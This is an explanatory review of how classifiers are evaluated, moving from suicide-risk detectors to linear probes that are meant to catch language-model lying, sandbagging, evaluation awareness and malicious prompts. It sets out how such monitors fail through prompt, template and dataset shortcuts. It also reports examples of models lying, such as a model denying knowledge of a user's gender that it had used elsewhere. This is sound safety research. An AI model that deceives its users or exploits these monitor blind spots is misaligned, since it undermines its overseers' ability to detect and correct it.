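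### Disagreement about the label

Splitting the data by author doesn't resolve disagreement over the right label. If two labellers agree on 85% of conversations, a classifier that copied the first one perfectly would score only 85% against the second. Reporting the classifier's score against each labeller separately would show this difference. *You Are What You Annotate* (2023) proposes training on individual judgements instead of a majority vote, with each labeller represented in the model.

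OpenAI reports that clinicians agreed 71 to 77% of the time when they reviewed its models' replies in sensitive conversations. They judged whether each reply was desirable, so the figure does not measure agreement on whether the user was in distress. It is also hard to interpret without knowing what share of replies they approved. Two clinicians approving replies at random would agree 68% of the time by chance if each approved 80%, but 50% of the time if each approved half.

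Judging the user may be harder still, and Anthropic describes users' intentions as often ambiguous. Even complete agreement on a label would not guarantee that it is correct, because people can conceal their distress. Song and colleagues cite a 2003 study in which 78% of patients who died by suicide had denied suicidal thoughts in their last conversations.

### Missing author information

Splitting data by author requires knowing which texts share an author, and privacy protections or careless data handling often remove this information. Boulila and colleagues could not check for overlapping authors because their merged dataset had not kept author identifiers. Anthropic tests its models on real conversations that users share anonymously through a feedback button, so it may be impossible to tell whether two conversations came from the same person.

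The simplest solution is for the company to assign each user to the training or test set, record only that assignment with each conversation, and then delete the account names. Outside researchers could use the split without being able to link a user's conversations to one another. They could not resample by user to calculate error bars, so the company would have to do that before deleting the account names.

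Information about gender, dialect or country may also be missing. *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes* (2026) explores using free-text user profiles in such cases. But its evaluation needed user identifiers to keep each person in a single part of the data, and anonymous chatbot conversations may have neither identifiers nor profiles.

### Rare cases in everyday use

Half of the posts in the dataset that Song and colleagues used are classed as suicidal. OpenAI estimates that, in ordinary use, 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, and 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. These estimates are uncertain because they depend on OpenAI's own detection methods.

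A classifier that finds 90% of the positive messages and wrongly flags 1% of the others would have an F1 of 0.94 on a balanced test set, and 99% of its flags would be correct. Among a million messages with OpenAI's rate, it would find 450 of the 500 positives but also wrongly flag about 10,000 other messages, so only 4% of its flags would be correct. OpenAI acknowledges this trade-off and compares it to testing for a rare disease.

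For half of the flags to be correct, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one in 2,200 harmless messages. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate was this low would take more than 6,000 independent harmless messages, even if the classifier flagged none of them. The 450 negative conversations in the example, from just 40 users, are far too few.

The acceptable number of false alarms depends on what happens after a flag. An unnecessary helpline banner is a minor inconvenience to a user, so a company might accept 20 mistaken banners for each correct one. It should demand far better precision before a flag leads to a call to the police or a locked account.

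## Classifiers of deception and intent in language models

The text classifiers in the previous section label what a user wrote. Researchers also build classifiers for the language model itself, to detect when it is lying, deliberately underperforming (sandbagging) or treating a prompt as a test. Related classifiers use the model's internal response to a prompt to detect whether the prompt is malicious.

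Like the depression detectors built on wav2vec, many of these classifiers are probes, which are small classifiers trained on the vectors that a large pretrained network produces. They can learn the same kind of shortcut, because a probe can use anything in those vectors that happens to match the labels.

### Training a linear probe

A language model splits text into short pieces called tokens. At each layer, it represents every token as a vector of up to several thousand numbers, called activations. A linear probe takes one of these vectors, *h*, or an average of several, and computes

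*p* = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

where σ is the logistic function and *p* is the estimated probability of, say, deception. Training adjusts only *w* and *b* to fit labelled examples and leaves the language model unchanged.

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, describe a common way to obtain the labels:

1. Take a simple factual statement, such as one about the size of blue whales.
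2. Insert it into a conversation as the model's reply, after a system prompt (an opening instruction that sets the model's role) to pretend to be an honest person.
3. Insert the same reply after a system prompt to pretend to be a deceptive person.
4. Record the activations for the reply, except for its last five tokens.
5. Train the probe to predict which system prompt preceded the reply.

The reply is the same in both conversations, so the label records which instruction the model received, not whether it lied. Researchers hope the instruction produces an internal state that also occurs when a model deceives someone without being told to.

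Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in 2025 that such a probe caught at least 96% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) found an error in how the published code set the threshold, and correcting it lowered the detection rate to 73.2%.

Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes with different settings. The wording of the two system prompts explained 70.6% of the variation in AUC, while the choice of factual statements explained 2.5%. With the standard wording, the average AUC across ten deception datasets was 0.689, and on one dataset it was 0.374. Probes trained on part of a dataset and tested on the rest reached an AUC of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. The activations contain enough information to separate the classes within a dataset, but some of that information may be specific to how the dataset was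 built.

### Instructions that give away the label

In many deception datasets, the system prompt completely reveals the label, whereas Ellie's follow-up questions only partly revealed who was depressed. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected 8,916 short answers from three language models. Each model answered every question once as a helpful assistant and once as a character who rejects basic facts, such as a flat-earther, so the system prompts alone were enough to label every answer correctly.

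To remove this cue, they also tested the probes with both answers inserted after the same character prompt. Another test made truth conflict with obedience. For example, if the prompt asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, the probe had to rank "(13)" as more truthful than "[11]". The table gives the AUCs of six probes on Llama 3.3 70B.

| Training data | Different prompts | Same prompt | Truth against obedience |
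|---|---|---|---|
| True and false facts | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Role-play of honest or deceptive characters | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" after such instructions | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Facts, plus instructions to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

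The first two probes' scores hardly changed when both answers followed the same prompt, and the system prompt could not have revealed the label during training for either probe. However, another probe used nearly the same honest and dishonest instructions as the one in the third row but a different method, and it scored 0.824 with a shared prompt. The training data alone therefore do not explain the differences between probes.

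Losing the prompt as a cue would not push an AUC below 0.5, so the scores of 0.438 and 0.328 need a further explanation. After a flat-earther prompt, the true answer is the less likely and less obedient one, so a probe that tracks likelihood or obedience would rank the answers backwards. All five earlier probes in the table scored below chance on the obedience test, which supports this explanation.

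A label can also coincide with another variable when the training data contain no lies. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) uses a game in which a model receives a secret bit, 0 or 1, and should report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. In conversations with allies, the true bit and the answer the game requires are always the same, so a probe trained only on these conversations could learn either. In conversations with rivals, the two are always opposite, so the probe's AUC for the true bit and its AUC for the required answer must add up to 1.

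For a model that had learned to deceive every rival, the probe trained only on conversations with allies had an AUC of 0.006 for the true bit. A probe trained on conversations with both allies and rivals reached 1.000 on the same activations, so the low AUC does not show that the model had stopped representing the truth. The second probe had about twice as many training examples, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from separating the two labels. The prompt also states the bit, and the probe may have picked up a retained copy of it.

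Jayabahu also ran a close equivalent of the interviewer-only test by inserting replies that stated no value for the bit. These replies could not be lies, but probes still distinguished honest from deceptive instructions. A high score for separating the two instructions is therefore not evidence that a probe detects lies.

### Templates, formats and trigger words

Testing a probe on new topics does not reveal a confound in the prompts if every topic uses the same template. *Rift* (2026) describes a probe that learned to separate lies from honest answers in one subject, such as geography, and then separated them perfectly in science and history. All the lies followed a prompt that began by proposing a fiction game, while all the honest answers followed short, direct questions. The paper acknowledges that the probe may have learned this difference between the prompts.

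Probes for evaluation awareness, meaning a model's recognition that a prompt is a test, have a similar problem. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) trained a probe to separate benchmark questions from ordinary user requests. The probe classified 98.8% of the benchmark questions as tests and none of the user requests. But when a language model rewrote user requests in benchmark formats, such as multiple choice, the probe classified 94.5% of them as tests.

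Probes for malicious prompts can depend on phrasing. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on one dataset of harmful requests and one of harmless requests. The probes were more than 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the same datasets. The researchers then replaced the harmful content but kept the sentence structure, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless rewrites. When the researchers also changed the phrasing, the probes flagged 0% to 17%.

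This is close to a template-only test, but the rewrites may have included altered versions of training prompts, which the probes would be unusually likely to mistake for harmful prompts. The probes also flagged 40 to 80% of harmless questions that contained alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process.

Simple text baselines can expose such cues without access to activations. Wang and colleagues found that a classifier that counted words and short phrases was 84 to 100% accurate on the same datasets. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) reports that word counts alone can predict the labels in public safety datasets. Length is another useful baseline. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that answer length often predicted falsehood as accurately as more sophisticated methods did. Before Devbunova matched benchmark questions and user requests by length, their median lengths were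 248 and 113 characters.

### Tests on new lies, datasets and models

Several teams have tried the equivalent of a speaker split by holding out whole groups of examples that share a template, scenario or source. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned language models to detect lies in half of the scenario types and tested them on the other half. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained probes for malicious prompts on all but one of 17 datasets and tested them on the remaining one. The forum post *eval awareness steering detects the test not the sabotage* describes a test of evaluation awareness on prompts with new framings but a matched format.

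In *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues compared how well a text-only sandbagging detector performed on text from a mixture of models and when the deceptive and honest text came from the same model.

| What changed in the test | Measure | Before | After | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New templates | AUC | 1.00 | 0.93–0.98 | Jayabahu |
| New framings | AUC | 0.99 | 0.81 | *eval awareness steering detects the test not the sabotage* |
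| New types of lie | AUC | 0.95 | 0.70–0.75 | Hopkins and colleagues |
| New source dataset | AUC | 0.996 | 0.912 | Fomin |
| Lies from training instead of prompts | Balanced accuracy | 0.81–0.85 | 0.50–0.65 | Cooney and colleagues |
| Both classes from one model | Share of deception found | 89% | 2% | Lin and colleagues |

The last result is the closest match to the speaker shortcut. The detector could also separate one model's honest text from another's, which confirms that it could recognise the author even when neither text was deceptive. A probe on activations cannot be tested across model families in the same way, because the numbers in one model's vectors have no counterpart in another's. Researchers have to train a new probe for each model and check whether the pattern of results repeats.

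Jayabahu's result is the most encouraging, but the new templates, like the old ones, required the model to compare two quantities to work out the secret bit. The result therefore shows that a probe can work on new wording, not that it can detect other kinds of lie.

In Fomin's collection, the source dataset is an even stronger cue than in the pooled depression data. Eleven of the 17 datasets contain only malicious or only harmless prompts. Based on the published sizes and class shares, a predictor given only the source dataset would have an AUC of about 0.97, compared with 0.70 for the five depression datasets. A separate classifier identified the source dataset with 96.6% accuracy, so a classifier of malicious prompts could have used this cue.

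Differences in class shares do not explain the whole drop. In one dataset, half of the prompts are malicious, so knowing the dataset does not help to classify them. Accuracy on it still fell from 94.5% when the probe had trained on other prompts from that dataset to 69.1% when it had not. The probe seems to have learned a rule that worked only in that dataset, as a depression detector might learn how patients sound in one clinic.

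Fomin tried seven remedies, including reweighting, adversarial training against a dataset classifier, and removing the directions that best identified the dataset. They changed the results on held-out datasets by −1.75 to +0.7 percentage points. Removing the dataset directions gave the worst result, which suggests that some of them also carried information about malicious intent. It is similarly difficult to remove a speaker's identity without losing signs of depression.

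The number of examples can again overstate the evidence. Hopkins and colleagues collected about 200,000 labelled examples, but from only 12 settings. Cooney and colleagues tested detectors on 13 models trained to lie, but these models cover only seven hidden behaviours and were built from two closely related base models. A confidence interval that treats every response as independent would be too narrow, just as it would be in depression detection if it treated speech segments from the same speaker as independent.

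### Randomising the examples

Researchers who study deception in language models have a large advantage over depression researchers because they can produce both labels under nearly identical conditions. A clinic would have to record each person both when depressed and when well to break the link between speaker and diagnosis. Deception researchers can ask a model the same question twice, or insert a true and a false answer after the same prompt.

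*Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* describes datasets of paired examples that share everything except the words that determine the label. In the dataset on truth, a false statement ends with words taken from a true statement about something else, so the same endings occur in both classes. The dataset has 1,151,844 rows from 37 kinds of relation, such as the relation between a thing and its unique property. The test holds out whole relations, so a probe cannot succeed just by memorising the ones in its training data.

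Researchers can also randomise cues that would otherwise stay fixed. In one version of the secret-bit game, the model answers with a letter, and the letters for 0 and 1 change on every trial, so a probe that tracks the letter cannot predict the bit. The most successful probe in the comparison by von Klinski and colleagues learned from examples in which truth and obedience conflicted. It scored perfectly on the obedience test, as expected from that training, but it also scored at least 0.900 on the character answers of all three models, both with different prompts and with the same prompt.

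Randomisation protects only against the cues that researchers vary. Von Klinski and colleagues devised three tests, covering likelihood, obedience and a character's stated beliefs, and the "Did you lie?" probe on Gemma 4 was nearly perfect on all of them. But its AUC was only 0.171 when true and false answers followed the same character prompt. The researchers conclude that further confounds probably remain.

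Devbunova's attempt to separate format from context also left the source of the prompts as a cue. After training on tests and user requests in both formats, the probe misclassified only 7.2% of the rewritten requests. But all the user requests came from one collection, ShareGPT, and all the tests came from others, so the probe could have learned to recognise ShareGPT's content. It also classified all 920 prompts from two safety benchmarks as ordinary use, which may not be a mistake if the language model itself could not recognise them as tests.

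Matched pairs can avoid differences in source but may introduce another cue. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a probe built from 16 pairs of prompts with the same task, style and length. One prompt in each pair presents the task as a test, for instance by mentioning a benchmark. The probe may therefore detect talk about testing rather than the model's recognition of a test, which could occur without such wording.

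### Labels without a questionnaire

A PHQ-8 score is an imperfect label, but participants complete the questionnaire separately from the recorded interview. No comparable measure exists for a language model's intentions, and a model that lied may lie again when asked about it. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) define strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. They argue that researchers do not yet have enough examples they can confidently label as strategic deception.

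Role-play is one reason to doubt labels of deception. In one benchmark scenario, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had to play a secret service agent hiding a security breach from the president. It gave a false assurance but also described the agent's posture and expression, as if writing fiction. In another scenario, a user asked a question about viruses and claimed to need the answer for a bioweapon. Gemma 3 27B gave a wrong answer and then told the user that it was deliberately disrupting the plan. Rules that compare an answer with the known facts would label both responses as deceptive, although the models may not have been trying to mislead anyone.

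A prompt can also change what a model treats as true. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, Gemini was hard to persuade otherwise. They suggest that its claim to be Qwen may reflect a changed belief rather than a lie. If so, a detector trained on such examples would learn to recognise a change of context rather than deception.

Hopkins and colleagues tried to reduce these problems by asking each question neutrally first, then applying pressure and looking for a contradiction. When another language model reviewed the results, about 25% of the labels changed, and 46% changed for one type of flattery. Some models had probably changed their answers at random, which the original rule counted as lying. Part of the reason classifiers transfer poorly to new types of lie may therefore be that the labels mean different things in different settings.

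Cooney and colleagues sought stronger evidence of belief by training models that write out their reasoning before answering. One model wrote in its reasoning that the user was female, and it used feminine forms when translating the user's words into French. When the user asked directly, it answered that it did not know their gender. This is better evidence of a lie than a false answer alone, because the model had used that information elsewhere.

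The method works only for models whose written reasoning reveals the belief, so it favours detectors that read that reasoning. One such detector had a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on these models, while the others ranged from 0.50 to 0.65. A similar circularity arose when language models predicted a depression rating from the same interview that produced it. Smith and colleagues add that labels based on written reasoning would count deception as honesty whenever the model does not write it down.

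Staged lies may also differ from spontaneous ones. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports AUCs of 0.94 and 0.98 for a detector on two Llama models, but also reports that the detector barely caught spontaneous deception. Only 9% and 4% of the deceptive responses were spontaneous. The rest followed an instruction to deceive, and the detector caught those almost perfectly. A detector that was perfect on the instructed responses and guessed on the spontaneous ones would score 0.95 and 0.98.

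Some of those spontaneous examples may be mislabelled. In one, the supposedly deceptive response disclosed a security breach in nearly the same words as the truthful response. The two kinds of deception are also hard to compare because they are labelled differently. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) takes its labels for instructed deception from the system prompt, but labels spontaneous deception by judging the responses. A detector could therefore perform differently on the two because of the labelling method, even if they looked the same inside the model.

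Von Klinski and colleagues use a narrower label that is easier to check. They count a statement as a lie if it contradicts the answer the model consistently gives as an ordinary assistant, which they establish by asking each question five times. Under this definition, a model playing a flat-earther is lying even if the user asked it to play that role. A probe tested on these labels can help identify statements that conflict with the model's usual answers, but its score does not measure how well it detects intent to deceive.
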